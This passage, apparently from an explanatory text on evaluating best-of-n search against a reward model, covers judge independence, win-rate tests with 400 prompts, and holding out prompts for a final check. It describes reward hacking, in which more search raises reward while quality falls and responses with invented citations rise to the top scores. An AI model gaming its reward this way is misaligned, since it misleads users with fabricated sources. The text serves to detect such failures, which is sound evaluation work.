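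The operator can run the search on the same prompts with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates and have the judge compare each result with an ordinary response. If the reward keeps rising while the win rate levels off, the extra search is wasting compute. If the win rate falls, the extra search is doing harm. Two reward models may use different scales, so the raw difference between their scores means little, and it is more useful to compare how each score changes as the search grows. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the test could miss a small decline.

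The judge also has to make different mistakes from the reward model. Two models trained on the same preferences may both favour long answers, and so may human raters who read quickly. For prompt refinement, the judge should see the user's original request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgments on held-out examples together with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

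An average can hide a rare but serious failure, so raters should also read the responses with the highest rewards. In the invented-citation example, a rater who read 100 ordinary responses would expect to find one with an invented citation. Among 100 responses returned by best-of-16, the rater would expect to find about 15, and those responses would have the highest scores.

A judge loses its independence if the operator keeps adjusting the search until the judge's scores are high. The prompts and the number of candidates then suit that judge's preferences, just as the responses suit the reward model's. The operator should therefore reserve some prompts and human ratings for a final check, and use them only after choosing every setting.
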